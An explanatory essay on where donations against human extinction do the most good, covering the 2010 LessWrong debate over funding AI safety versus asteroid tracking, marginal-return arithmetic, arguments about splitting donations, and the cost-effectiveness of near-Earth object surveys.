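# Where to spend money against human extinction: funding the highest expected return, and the objection that astronomy should come first

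## What the dispute is about and how it began

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential for a good future. The usual examples are engineered pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and artificial intelligence that its makers cannot control. A few charities and private donors spend money on lowering such risks, and they disagree about where it should go. One view is that it should go wherever the next dollar has the highest expected return. Many people who hold that view conclude that the best recipients are AI safety organisations, whose stated aim is to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. One objection to that conclusion is based on astronomy, which is sometimes proposed as a thing to fund and sometimes as a model of how to fund.

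A donor with $100 million might have to choose among three proposals. In the first, researchers want to study how to keep powerful AI systems safe. In the second, astronomers want to build a survey telescope to catalogue asteroids that pass near the Earth. In the third, another team wants a telescope to search much further out, for traces of other civilisations and of whatever may have ended them. Each applicant can argue that the grant would lower the chance of human extinction, but only the asteroid team can say with any precision by how much. Much of the dispute is about how far that precision should count in that proposal's favour.

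### The arithmetic of a small cut in risk

The expected value of a choice is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability. The philosopher Nick Beckstead applied this idea to extinction in a comment on *Singularity Summit* (2010), a blog post by the charity evaluator GiveWell. Counting only people who already existed, Beckstead estimated that lowering the risk by 1% would save 70 million expected lives.

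The same calculation applies to much smaller effects. Suppose the donor's $100 million lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. With about 8 billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected lives, or $12,500 for each. Nobody could identify the 8,000 people, because the money has a one-in-a-million chance of saving everybody and otherwise changes nothing. The estimate of 8,000 also leaves out all future generations, and counting them in full would make it many orders of magnitude larger.

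A donor deciding today needs to know the marginal return, the expected good done by the next dollar, which can be very different from the average return on money already spent. Asteroid surveys, for example, may have been an excellent purchase in the past and still be a poor use of the next dollar, because astronomers have already found most of the very largest asteroids and the remaining search is expensive for what it adds. *How much funding would it take to fully fund all extinction risk*, a forum post, cites an estimate from Newberry (2021), *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects*, that spending $1.2 billion to find every remaining asteroid wider than 10 kilometres would lower the chance of extinction over the next hundred years by one in 300 billion. Counting only people now alive, that is about $45 billion per expected life saved. The same post cites an estimate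 by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that spending $250 billion on health systems would lower extinction risk by about one in 2.2 million, or roughly $69 million per life.

A grant's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happens with it and what would happen without it. If NASA would have paid for the survey anyway, the donor has saved NASA money without making anyone safer. The same reasoning applies to a grant to an AI safety group that already has as much money as it can use.

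### The exchange of August 2010

The argument developed on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning that Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the year before. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small charity now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The Institute wanted to bring about "friendly" AI, whose goals are compatible with human welfare, and to prevent unsafe AI. It depended on donations, including some from LessWrong's readers.

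Some people already had doubts about the charity, as distinct from the danger. In June 2010 Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the post Beckstead commented on, told GiveWell's readers that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and deserved serious discussion, but that he did not consider SIAI a strong opportunity for a donor. Later in the thread he described an "enormous gulf" between accepting that existential risk matters and concluding that existential risk charities are the best ones to support.

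In August a LessWrong user called XiXiDu raised the question of evidence more bluntly in *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* He wrote that he could follow much of the reasoning on the site but could not judge whether it had any foundation. The arguments supported one another, which he compared to a castle in the air, and he asked what data lay behind the probability estimates. He said people were giving considerable amounts of money although no third party had examined the claims and there was no peer review. He wondered why well-known writers on the future of technology, such as Vernor Vinge, Robin Hanson and Ray Kurzweil, were not raising the same alarm. He also reported that educated people outside the community had told him too many questions remained open to justify neglecting nearer dangers that might also wipe everyone out.

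XiXiDu was one of the Institute's donors, as he mentioned in the comments, and was not hostile to it. Yudkowsky replied at length and told him, among other things, to discount each claim by its probability and then give everything to the option with the highest marginal expected utility. The post drew more than 500 comments. XiXiDu later called it outdated and said he could do much better, but he left its conclusions unchanged.

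Jonah Sinick, a graduate student in mathematics who posted as multifoliaterose, turned this general unease into a question that was answerable in principle. He had complained in *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010) that extravagant statements by SIAI's staff put serious people off the subject. On 17 August, in *Other Existential Risks* (2010), he separated two claims he took SIAI to be making. The first was that, at the margin, an organisation with SIAI's resources could best prevent catastrophe by promoting friendly AI, opposing unsafe AI and encouraging rational thought. The second was that giving to SIAI was the most cost-effective way for a donor to reduce existential risk.

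Sinick inferred both claims from the Institute's mission statement and Yudkowsky's writings, and he invited the Institute to confirm or correct them, so they are not quite its own words. Separating them is still useful, because a donor can believe that AI is the right target but think that another group would use the money better. Sinick noted that some LessWrong readers were confident of both claims, some of neither and some of exactly one.

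He spent the rest of the post on the first claim, leaving the part about rational thought for another day. Any argument for it, he wrote, had to consist of a quantitative comparison between work on AI and work on other existential risks, and to his knowledge SIAI had published nothing of the kind. He then went through the arguments that people on the site had offered in its place:

- Superhuman AI may come soon. Yudkowsky expected it in one to ten decades, and probably towards the lower end. Sinick granted that if this was right then the first claim was true, but he saw no reason to assign it a high probability.
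- A friendly AI would greatly reduce every other risk. Sinick agreed, but human-level AI might be so far off that humanity would first have to survive the other risks without its help.
- Humanity must get AI right eventually or perish, so it may as well concentrate on that. Sinick thought there was something to this. He still judged that the chance to avert nearer catastrophes was worth more.
- Risks from advanced technology get less attention than the rest. His impression was that all existential risks got very little, and he added that a problem may be neglected precisely because people know that they can do nothing about it.
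- Nuclear war or a shortage of resources would probably leave survivors. Sinick replied that an event which permanently kept humanity from a very good future was an existential risk whether or not anyone survived it.

The first of these replies has weakened the most over time. Sinick made his whole position conditional on the timescale, and AI progress since 2010 has removed much of the reason for his doubt. His other replies do not depend on the date in the same way, and the fourth still applies to anyone who treats a small budget as proof of a high marginal return.

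Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, answered the fourth point in the comments. He argued that work against most existential risks gets funded because of smaller, more likely versions of the same risks. Governments pay for countermeasures to engineered diseases because an outbreak could kill a great many people, and those countermeasures also give some protection against a plague that could kill everyone. In 2010 AI had almost no smaller version that worried people, apart from early interest in "machine ethics" for military drones. This is a better argument that AI risk was neglected than a comparison of budgets alone, because it explains why the work would be underfunded even if it were worth doing.

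Another commenter responded to the fifth point with arithmetic from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If a disaster only delayed humanity's expansion into space by 10,000 years, cutting the risk of that disaster by 10% would be worth about as much as cutting existential risk by 0.0001%. Sinick accepted the reasoning and said he was concerned with permanent obstructions. That left the factual question of whether a civilisation that had burned its easily reached fuel could rebuild after a collapse, and the commenters who discussed it disagreed.

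Sinick concluded that reasonable people could hold different views about which risks deserved most attention, and that SIAI could credibly make the first claim, but not with confidence. He thought it best to gather more information about all existential risks before concentrating on one, and added that he might be totally wrong.

### What a comparison would need

One reader of *Other Existential Risks* proposed a formula for the comparison that Sinick wanted. For each risk, it would use the current probability of disaster, the money already going into prevention, and the relative fall in risk that 1% more money would bring. Another reader replied that the probability and the fall in risk could only be guesses. The one exception he could think of was asteroid impacts, which had become the standard example of a risk with real numbers attached. He thought the world already seemed to spend adequately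 on those.

For AI the attempt looks quite different. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, another LessWrong post, starts from the idea that a body of good papers in the right journals would persuade more AI researchers to take safety seriously. It uses three quantities: A, the probability that someone creates an AI; R, the fraction of researchers whom a hundred good papers would convince; and C, the cost of one such paper. Suppose that AI is safe if a convinced researcher builds it and fatal otherwise. A hundred papers then cost 100 × C and lower the risk by A × R, so each dollar lowers it by

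A × R ÷ (100 × C).

If A is one half, R is 1% and C is $50,000, all invented for illustration, a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk costs $1,000, against $100 million in the donor's example above. If R is instead one in a million, the cost rises to $10 million. Nobody had measured R in 2010, and it is hard to see how anybody could have. The formula does meet Sinick's request in one sense, since it turns a conviction about AI into a number he could compare with another, and it also shows exactly where XiXiDu's complaint applies.

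Sinick later withdrew part of his criticism. In February 2014 he added a note to the top of *Other Existential Risks* saying that the Institute, by then called MIRI, had changed substantially and that the criticisms did not apply to it as it then stood. In a longer note on *Existential Risk and Public Relations* he said that he had worked from a somewhat unrepresentative picture of SIAI. He still thought his concerns were legitimate, but less important than he had supposed at the time. Both notes are about the organisation, and a charity's reform does not show whether the next dollar does more against AI risk or against asteroids. Neither note mentions that anyone had since made that comparison.

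### Three forms of the astronomy objection

People who say that astronomy should come first can mean quite different things by it:

- Fund asteroid tracking, because astronomers can count the dangerous objects and calculate the risk, which nobody can do for AI.
- Fund astronomical observation, because the presence or absence of other civilisations in the sky may show what destroys them.
- Fund work on existential risk as governments fund astronomy, as patient science whose priorities the researchers agree on among themselves.

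Sinick tentatively held the first form. In the comments under XiXiDu's post he wrote that money for an asteroid programme would probably reduce existential risk more than money for research on friendly AI, assuming the programme cost no more than a few hundred million dollars. He said it would take a careful argument to change his mind. Walsh (2017), in *The Right Price for Defending Against Existential Risk of Asteroids*, called NASA's budget for near-Earth objects, then $50 million a year, a pittance beside what was at stake. By then NASA had located less than a third of the more than 10,000 objects larger than a football field that it was supposed to find. Walsh's argument supports spending more on asteroids, but does not by itself show that they should come before AI safety. One commenter on Sinick's post worried less about asteroids because the danger is so easy to grasp that somebody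 else would campaign about it if he did not.

The second form comes from Joshua Z's 2015 LessWrong post, *Astronomy, space exploration and the Great Filter*. The Great Filter is whatever makes it very unlikely that lifeless matter becomes a civilisation visible across space. If it lies in humanity's future, better telescopes might detect civilisations that failed and help humanity avoid their mistakes. But Joshua Z claimed less than the objection requires. Many possible filters would leave nothing for present instruments to see, and he left open whether astronomy is good value compared with other ways of reducing existential risk.

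The third form is a reconstruction, and no one is known to defend it in full. Sinick's advice to gather information about all the risks comes closest, but he was advising on what to study and did not propose that researchers settle the priorities among themselves. The third form is also the only one a donor could accept while still giving every dollar to AI safety.

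## The case for funding the option with the highest expected return

A donor who gives every dollar to AI safety is usually applying a rule from Yudkowsky's reply to XiXiDu in August 2010. Under this rule, the donor discounts each option by the probability that its claims are true, then gives everything to the one with the highest marginal return. XiXiDu had thought that his doubts made it unreasonable to give everything to one option, and Yudkowsky answered that this kind of doubt was no reason to split the money. He made an exception for donors with enough money to lower that marginal return.

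The rule is not specific to AI, and a donor who follows it could end up paying for asteroid surveys. It also requires less certainty than people often suppose. In a discussion on GiveWell's blog that same month, one commenter wanted donors to be confident that a charity's work was effective, because a charity trying to reduce existential risk might end life instead. Paul Crowley replied that a donor need only expect the gift to lower the risk on balance. That is arithmetically correct if the donor also counts the possible harm. For example, a grant with a 60% chance of lowering the risk by one unit and a 40% chance of raising it by one unit has an expected benefit of a 0.2-unit reduction in risk.

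### One option for a small donor

The economist Steven Landsburg argued for concentrating gifts in a 1997 column for the online magazine Slate. He had in mind donors who care only about what charities achieve, and not about thanks or the pleasure of giving. Write U(x, y, z) for the total good that three charities do when they have x, y and z dollars. The donor adds Δx, Δy and Δz, which together make up a fixed budget. If the budget is small beside what the charities already have, the good it does is very nearly

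Uₓ·Δx + U_y·Δy + U_z·Δz,

where Uₓ is the marginal return at the first charity, and so on. Moving a dollar from a charity with a lower marginal return to one with a higher marginal return always increases this total, so the donor does best by moving every dollar to the highest. *The one charity theorem*, a short proof posted online, adds that exact ties are so improbable that a small donor can ignore them.

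Landsburg also had an answer for donors who split their gifts because they are unsure. If U is the expected good, it already accounts for any doubt about what a charity will do with its money, and so does the ranking. Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity* makes the same point by comparing a lottery ticket with a 60% chance of winning to one with a 50% chance. The second might win when the first loses, but the reverse is more likely, so all the money should go on the first.

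The proof requires returns to change smoothly as spending increases. A half-built survey telescope can't find asteroids, so the first dollar towards one may achieve nothing unless other donors pay for the rest. A small donor can still use the rule by estimating how much the gift raises the chance that the project will be fully funded. A donor who could buy the whole telescope should compare it with whatever else the same sum would buy, because the return on the first dollar doesn't indicate the return on the whole telescope.

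### Several options for a large donor

Suppose that spending x million dollars on an option lowers the risk by a·ln(1 + x/s) units, where a unit might be a one-in-a-million cut in the chance of extinction. Each extra million does a little less than the one before, and the marginal return is a/(s + x) units per million dollars. The number a sets the scale of the option's effect, and s is the spending, in millions of dollars, at which the marginal return has fallen to half its starting value. For illustration, let option A have a = 100 and s = 100, and let option B have a = 10 and s = 50.

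The first million does about 1.0 units of good in A and 0.2 in B. A donor with $1 million should give it all to A. So should a donor with $100 million, because the last of those millions still does about 0.5 units there. The marginal return in A falls to 0.2 only after A has had $400 million, and until then B is not worth funding at all. Beyond that point the donor should keep the two marginal returns equal:

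100/(100 + x) = 10/(50 + y), which gives x = 400 + 10y,

with x for the millions in A and y for the millions in B. Whenever the two returns differ, the donor could do more good by moving a dollar from the lower to the higher.

| Budget ($ million) | To A | To B | Return on the next million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 400 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 510 | 500 | 10 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 945 | 55 | 0.10 |
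| 5,000 | 4,582 | 418 | 0.02 |

With $1,000 million, the best division between A and B lowers the risk by about 242 units. Giving everything to A lowers it by about 240, which is less than 1% below the best result, while an even split lowers it by only 203. Ignoring B makes so little difference because A is much stronger. If B had the same values as A, an even split would lower the risk by 358 units, and giving everything to one of them would still lower it by 240, a third less.

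The best option also depends on what other people have already given. If A has received $500 million and B has received nothing, the next million produces 0.17 units in A and 0.2 in B, so a small donor should give only to B until B has received $10 million.

Yudkowsky's discount for doubt multiplies a. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that the claims behind A are true, and that A does nothing if they are false. Then a falls from 100 to 10, and the first million dollars does 0.1 units in A, half of what it does in B. The best division of $1,000 million changes from $945 million for A and $55 million for B to $475 million and $525 million. Two donors can therefore follow the rule exactly and still differ by $470 million in what they give to A, because they disagree about one probability. XiXiDu had asked where such probabilities come from, and the rule provides no way to estimate them.

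### Why investors spread their money

In *Ozy vs. Scott on Charity Baskets* (2014), Ozy and Scott Alexander debated on Alexander's blog whether charity resembles the stock market. Ozy pointed out that sensible people do not put all their savings into the one share they expect to rise most, and thought that a society of careful givers would likewise support many charities. Alexander replied that Ozy had conflated two reasons for spreading money, only one of which applies to charity.

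Alexander would refuse a gamble with a 66% chance of multiplying his salary by ten and a 33% chance of reducing it to nothing, because a person needs the first dollars of income far more than the later ones. He then imagines a disease that infects 100,000 people a year, of whom doctors save 10,000. The same gamble would save either everybody or nobody, and about 66,000 people in expectation (Alexander's figure of 56,000 is a slip). He would take this gamble, because the last life saved matters as much as the first.

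Diminishing returns are the reason that does carry over, as with A and B. Alexander thought they rarely affect an individual, who can look up how much each charity already has and whose gift is too small to change which one is best. Ozy agreed that most individuals should give to one charity, but wanted variety across society as a whole. With the numbers above, little disagreement remains. If a thousand donors give $1 million each in turn, and each picks the option with the higher marginal return at the time, about $945 million goes to A and $55 million to B without anyone splitting a gift.

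Landsburg tested the habit of splitting donations between charities with a thought experiment. Someone plans to give $100 to CARE, an aid charity, today and $100 to the American Cancer Society tomorrow. If a stranger gives $100 to CARE first, the donor would hardly decide that CARE no longer needs the money and give to the American Cancer Society instead. Yet the donor's own $100 has no more effect on world hunger than the stranger's, so it is no better a reason to switch charities. Landsburg concluded that people who split are buying satisfaction for themselves. Salmon, in *On giving to charity*, fairly objected that Landsburg had no grounds for treating the total gift as fixed. If splitting keeps a donor interested enough to give twice as much, it may well do more good, and the rule should count the extra money among the effects of splitting.

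This argument doesn't cover how donors invest their own wealth. *Most donors get risk wrong*, a post on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, advises large donors to take more risk with their grants and less with the wealth that funds them, which for some holders of AI shares is all in a single stock.

People seem to split their donations by habit. In "Heuristics and Biases in Charity" (2011), Baron and Szymanska asked volunteers to divide money between a more efficient and a less efficient charity. The volunteers gave some to the less efficient one, and in one study they did so even though they recognised that a different division would be more efficient. Chan and Feldman repeated the experiments with 1,403 Americans in "Factors impacting effective altruism" (2025) and found the same tendency. The effect was 0.63 standard deviations when each charity ran one project, and 1.18 when the less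 efficient charity ran several.

Their volunteers also favoured charities with lower past costs, even when an extra dollar would do as much good at either. A LessWrong summary of the original chapter, *Heuristics and biases in charity*, gives an example of how this can mislead donors. One charity has saved a life for every $900 and another for every $1,400. But the first may now need $2,000 for each further life because it has run out of good projects, while the second may need only $800 because it has already paid its fixed costs.

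The experiments on splitting are harder to interpret. In a review accompanying Espinosa's *Understanding biases and heuristics in charity donations* (2024), a formal recommendation of the replication, Amanda Geiser questioned the label "less efficient" for some scenarios. In these, one charity ran five projects, each with a 70% chance of success, and the other ran one project with a 75% chance. The five projects have a lower expected value but also less risk. Whether the volunteers made a mistake depends on whether donors may reasonably avoid risk when other people's welfare is at stake.

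### Risk aversion on other people's behalf

An expected-value calculation weights each possible improvement by its probability p. In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak (2023) defends letting cautious donors use a smaller weight r(p), so that improvements that occur only in the luckier cases count for less. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of 0.25.

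Buchak imagines a donor with $200 and two charities, each of which will turn $100 into either 1 or 2 units of good. Let the chance of the better result be one half for each. Giving all $200 to one charity yields 2 units for certain and a 50% chance of 2 more. That is worth 3 units in expectation, but only 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.5 to the cautious donor. The value of splitting depends on how the two bets are related:

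- If exactly one of the charities will succeed, splitting yields 3 units for certain, and the cautious donor clearly prefers it.
- If they succeed or fail independently, splitting is worth 2.625.
- If they succeed or fail together, splitting is worth 2.5 and gains nothing.

The expected value is 3 in every case, so splitting the money makes no difference to a donor who maximises it. A cautious donor gets little protection from splitting a donation between two AI safety groups that rely on the same theory of how AI will develop.

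Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that people may be as cautious as they like with their own lives, but should maximise expected value when choosing between gambles with other people's welfare. Null, in an economics paper on how donors choose, likewise treats it as inefficient when a risk-averse donor accepts less expected social value to reduce variance. The people who would have benefited from the higher expected value lose out so that the donor can have peace of mind.

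A practical reply, which Buchak largely accepts, is that the calculation above assumes a world with no risk except the donor's own. *On not diversifying charity*, a LessWrong post, describes one charity with $10 million, another with $5 million, and a donor with $100 who fears that either may be a fraud. Splitting the $100 barely changes how well the total funding is diversified. It would make sense if the donor cared how many lives their own gift saves, rather than how many people die overall. Buchak notes that if the background is uncertain enough, even a cautious donor should choose the option with the higher expected value. The future of humanity is extremely uncertain, so caution seems a weak reason for a small donor to split, though it is a stronger one for a donor who provides most of a field's money.

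Risk aversion also favours work on extinction more than people tend to expect. Buchak compares a programme that reliably adds about 1 unit of good with one that cuts the chance of a disaster that would destroy 100 units by one percentage point. The expected values are equal, but a risk-averse donor prefers the second programme because it makes the worst outcome less likely.

Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown probabilities, has the opposite effect. Suppose an asteroid grant lowers the risk by exactly 1 unit, and an AI grant lowers it by anything from 0 to 4. One method that Buchak discusses gives a weight α to the most favourable estimate and 1 − α to the least favourable. A neutral donor, with α = 0.5, values the AI grant at 2 units and funds it. A donor with α = 0.2 values it at 0.8 and funds the asteroid grant. This may be the most respectable argument for preferring to fund work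 on a danger whose probability astronomers can measure. Snowden's challenge also applies, though, because the donor gives up expected lives to avoid a kind of uncertainty that the beneficiaries might not mind.

Doubt about morality may be another reason to split donations. A commenter on *Heuristics and biases in charity* cited a model by Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord in which the moral theories a person finds plausible bargain like parties in a parliament, so each might get a share of the budget. Another commenter objected with the example of a donor who is about to divide $100 between a futurist institute and an animal charity, then remembers having anonymously given the animal charity $100 earlier in the year. The commenter thought it would be bizarre to send the whole $100 to the institute for that reason, since the donor has learned nothing about morality or what the money will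 do.

### Other donors and later decisions

The donors who reproduced the best division between A and B took turns and could see the running totals, but real donors often choose at the same time and on the same advice. *Diversity In Giving* (2011) quotes a friend's suggestion that individuals should perhaps diversify or choose partly at random if people's choices are correlated. EA Forum's *Philanthropic diversification* cites the same danger as a reason for donors to coordinate. The problem is most serious when the options are close. If the thousand donors all give to A at once, they lose less than 1% of the possible good, but they would lose a third if the two options were equally strong. Alexander conceded that donors who could not see one another's gifts might do best to divide their money in the proportions they hoped everyone would use, but he thought published budgets made this unnecessary.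 That is true for large, established charities, but accounts that come out a year late are not much use in a small field where a few grants can double a group's income.

Other funders may also react to a gift. If each dollar for A leads someone else to move d dollars from A to B, the donor's counterfactual effect is (1 − d) × 1.0 + d × 0.2 units per million, or 0.6 when d is one half. Giving to A remains the better choice until displacement is complete (d = 1), when both options have the same effect. The comparison changes if the other funder would spend the freed money on something worse than B, or would match a gift to B, so a donor who suspects either would need to find out.

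The way donors give also affects how charities behave. One commenter on *Heuristics and biases in charity* worried that giving everything to the top-ranked charity rewards whichever organisation is best at faking results, and suggested that spreading the money would make cheating less profitable. The reply was that spreading also makes real improvement less profitable, and that GiveWell sends most of its money to its top choice while relying on audits and independent checks to catch fakes. That reply depends on the checks working, and they are much easier to carry out on malaria nets than on research into a catastrophe that has never happened.

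The best reason to depart from the simple rule is that a donor can learn from small grants. *Philanthropic diversification* observes that active donors may find it easier to get information from the charities they support. Suppose that giving $1 million to B is worth 0.2 units, compared with 1.0 for A, but has a 5% chance of showing that B really yields 2.0 units per million. The trial gives up 0.8 units. If the donor has another $50 million to give, and returns stay roughly constant over that range, then switching to B would gain 50 units. A 5% chance of that gain is worth 2.5 units, so the trial is worthwhile. With only $10 million left, the chance is worth 0.5 units, and the trial is not worthwhile. The value of information therefore depends on how much the donor has left to give, which makes trial grants sensible for a foundation but rarely worthwhile for someone giving $1,000 a year.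 In either case the donor is still maximising expected return, because that return includes the value of what the donor would learn from the grant.

### Neglect as evidence

In the formula a/(s + x), the return on the next dollar falls as x, the money an option already has, rises. When x is much larger than s, the return is almost inversely proportional to x, so a field with a tenth of the money offers about ten times the marginal return if a is the same. Supporters of AI safety used this reasoning in 2010. One reader of Sinick's *Other Existential Risks* wrote that even if AI was not the biggest existential risk, the very low investment in it might make it the best use of marginal time or money.

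Sinick answered that people may neglect a problem because they know they can do nothing about it. Such a problem has a small a in the formula. Suppose option C has a = 1, s = 100 and no funding. Its first million dollars does 0.01 units of good. Option A, after receiving $900 million, still does 0.1 units with its next million, ten times as much. Someone who looked up C's budget would learn that x is zero but would learn nothing about a.

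A small budget can even be evidence of a low return. If other funders are competent and share the donor's goals, they will already have moved money around until marginal returns are equal, and the options still with small budgets will be those with little to offer. A commenter on the exchange between Ozy and Scott pointed out that stock market investors quickly bid up any share with a higher expected return than the rest, but that no process this efficient directs money to charities. Neglect therefore counts in an option's favour when other funders would have passed it over for some reason unrelated to its merits.

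Shulman's point that governments mostly guard against smaller, more likely versions of a danger was a reason in 2010 to expect work on AI risk to be neglected. That reason weakens as AI systems begin to cause ordinary harm, because governments and companies then have their own reasons to pay for some of the work. A donor who gave in 2010 because the work was neglected would then have to check again who else is paying and what they are paying for.

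## Asteroid tracking: the case for a danger that can be counted

Outsiders can check asteroid tracking more easily than any other work on extinction risk. Astronomers can estimate how many near-Earth objects exist (asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to the Earth's), count the ones they have found, and calculate where most of those will be for decades to come. A donor who pays for a survey can later look up how many objects it found.

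The grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2013) collected the main estimates of how many asteroids there are and how often they hit Earth. The long-run frequency of impacts is estimated from craters. An asteroid 1 kilometre wide leaves a crater about fifteen times its width, and such craters form about once in a million years. Astronomers estimate the current number of asteroids by sampling. NASA's WISE telescope scanned the whole sky twice in infrared between January 2010 and February 2011, and astronomers extrapolated from its observations to a total of 981 near-Earth asteroids wider than 1 kilometre. They had already found 911 of them, or 93%.

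In 1998 Congress set a goal of finding 90% of these asteroids by 2008. NASA missed the deadline but reached the target a few years later, and anyone could see both. There was no way to measure what share of the AI problem SIAI had solved, because nobody knew how large the problem was.

### Sinick and Tyler in 2010

Sinick preferred funding an asteroid programme to funding research on friendly AI, even though he did not think a strike was likely. He thought that funding AI research at that time was very unlikely to raise the chance of safe AI by much. The small but dependable benefit of an asteroid programme costing a few hundred million dollars could therefore make it the better choice.

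Tim Tyler, another commenter, replied that asteroid strikes are so rare that beating them is "a really low standard", and that machine intelligence projects easily met it. He said the detailed justification was too long for a comment, and Sinick asked for it.

Tyler's point was about P, the probability of the disaster, and Sinick's was about f, the fraction of that probability a grant removes. The grant lowers extinction risk by P × f. Suppose P is one in a million for asteroids and 10% for AI, and an asteroid programme removes all of the asteroid risk. If a grant of the same size removes a millionth of the AI risk, the asteroid programme does ten times as much good. If the grant removes a ten-thousandth, AI research does ten times as much good. Tyler's reply does set an upper limit, though, because even a perfect asteroid defence cannot lower extinction risk by more than P.

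Another commenter asked Sinick how he could know that research on friendly AI was premature unless a small team first attempted it. Sinick answered that they might both be relying on information they could not easily share, and that people with different beliefs could reasonably fund different projects. That is a sensible way for a community to handle disagreement, but f for AI remained unknown.

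### Matheny's estimate

Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, had already put numbers on the asteroid side. The calculation has four steps:

- The chance that an extinction-level asteroid hits the Earth in the next century is about one in a million.
- Spending $20 billion over the century on detection and deflection would halve that chance, a cut of one in 2 million.
- If humanity survives, 10 billion people will be alive at any time for another 1.6 million years. That is 1.6 × 10¹⁶ years of life.
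- The programme therefore saves 8 billion years of life in expectation, at $2.50 each.

Even if humanity is going to die out within 1,000 years anyway, the cost of asteroid tracking rises only to $4,000 per year of life saved. Newberry notes that government programmes commonly value a year of life at more than $100,000. But most of the value comes from future generations. If only the 8 billion people now alive are counted, $20 billion saves 4,000 expected lives, at $5 million each.

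The size of the future matters a great deal when a donor compares asteroid defence with malaria nets, but much less when they compare it with AI safety, because both grants protect the same future and its value cancels out. The donor then only needs to compare how much each grant cuts extinction risk per dollar. On Matheny's figures, $100 million spent on asteroids lowers the risk by one in 400 million, so an AI safety grant of that size would only have to lower it by more.

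Sinick's lower price makes the standard much harder to meet. If $300 million removed the whole one-in-a-million risk, each $100 million would lower the risk by one in 3 million. A few hundred million dollars might buy a survey telescope but would not also pay for much deflection. Aerospace Corporation (2021) put the cost of a deflection campaign at about $1 billion per launch.

The ceiling also limits what a very large donor could achieve. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* examines the cost of lowering the probability of extinction by 0.01%, or one in 10,000, and uses the same one-in-a-million chance of an extinction-level impact per century. Even eliminating the asteroid danger entirely would achieve only a hundredth of that reduction this century.

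### What the surveys did to the next dollar

In 2010 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, estimated that asteroid impacts would kill about 91 people a year. Before astronomers began surveying the sky for asteroids, the estimate had been over 1,000. Both figures are long-run averages, since almost every year has no deaths and a very rare one has millions or billions. The council attributed roughly half of the remaining danger to the 15% of asteroids wider than 1 kilometre that astronomers had not yet found.

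Alan Harris, the scientist behind that estimate, asked in 2012 whether further surveys were worth their cost. By then he put the toll at 64 deaths a year. Another sixteen years of work, at roughly $1 billion, would reduce it to 33. Counting 31 fewer deaths in each of those sixteen years, that came to about $2 million per death avoided. But a good catalogue stays useful for longer, and over a century the same reduction would cost about $320,000 per death avoided, if people could deflect the asteroids found or evacuate the area.

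Harris considered $2 million expensive as insurance and thought the real value of the surveys was their science. A government could reasonably disagree, since the US road safety agency values a life at around $14.2 million, according to the Darden School of Business. The surveys therefore look like a good purchase for taxpayers, but a poor one for a donor who, by the figure Newberry uses, can save a life for about $3,500 through the most effective charities.

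Marginal return falls even more steeply if only extinction is counted. Newberry estimates that past surveys cost $600 million. Before those surveys, the chance of an impact by an object wider than 10 kilometres was about one in 1.5 million per century. Newberry assumes a 1% chance that such an impact would kill everyone and a 1-in-20 chance that early detection would avert the damage. Multiplying these three probabilities gives a reduction in extinction risk of one in 3 billion.

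The surveys then lowered the estimated chance of such an impact to about one in 150 million. Finishing the search would cost twice as much as all the earlier work, for about a hundredth of the benefit.

| Programme | Cost | Cut in extinction risk | Cut per $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinick's price, removing all of Matheny's risk | $0.3 billion | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 3 million |
| Matheny: detection and deflection | $20 billion | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 400 million |
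| Newberry: surveys up to 2021 | $0.6 billion | 1 in 3 billion | 1 in 18 billion |
| Newberry: finishing the search | $1.2 billion | 1 in 300 billion | 1 in 3.6 trillion |

Finishing the search costs about 200 times as much per life as the past surveys did, although Newberry's own prices seem to show the opposite. Counting a future of 100 trillion lives, Newberry gives $18,000 per life for the past surveys and just under $1,800 for finishing the search. The lower price omits both the 1% and the 1-in-20 factor, and including them raises it to about $3.6 million.

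### Learning that the risk was low

Astronomers have lowered the estimated risk of an asteroid impact by surveying the most dangerous objects and finding that none was on course to hit the Earth. The asteroids' orbits did not change, and nobody has ever deflected an asteroid that was going to hit. In Newberry's figures, the estimated chance per century of an impact by an object between 1 and 10 kilometres wide fell from one in 5,000 to one in 120,000.

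Carl Shulman has described asteroid risk as mostly solved. Asteroids rarely change their orbits much, so a good calculation holds for decades, and astronomers know where nearly all the large ones will be this century. The average impact rate over millions of years is therefore a poor guide to this century's risk. A LessWrong reader objected to Shulman's description, arguing roughly that finding no large object on a collision course hardly changes the average rate at which they hit the Earth, just as a driver who sees no car heading straight for him learns very little about his chance of an accident that year. The comparison fails because traffic is much less predictable than asteroid orbits.

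Before an asteroid survey begins, its value lies in the chance that it will find something and that people will then be able to act. For objects between 1 and 10 kilometres, Newberry's assumptions put that chance at one in 5,000 times one in 20, or one in 100,000. The fall in the estimated risk was about nineteen times larger. A charity that claimed the whole fall as its achievement would be taking credit for the luck that no large asteroid was on the way this century. If nobody could deflect an asteroid or prepare for its impact, the survey would have lowered the estimate just as much without saving anyone, although donors could still have used the result to decide to spend their money elsewhere.

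The asteroid Apophis shows how tracking can rule out an impact. It is about 340 metres wide and will pass within 20,000 miles of the Earth in April 2029. Radar measurements in March 2021 reduced the uncertainty about its position in 2029 from hundreds of kilometres to a few, which ruled out its remaining possible impacts, including one in 2068 (ESA NEO Coordination Centre, *Newsletter November 2026*, 2026).

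The other asteroid, 2024 YR4, caused a formal alert in January 2025, when its estimated chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032 passed 1%, the level at which NASA must notify the rest of the US government. By the end of February, new observations had reduced its estimated chance of hitting the Earth in the next century to almost nothing, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025).

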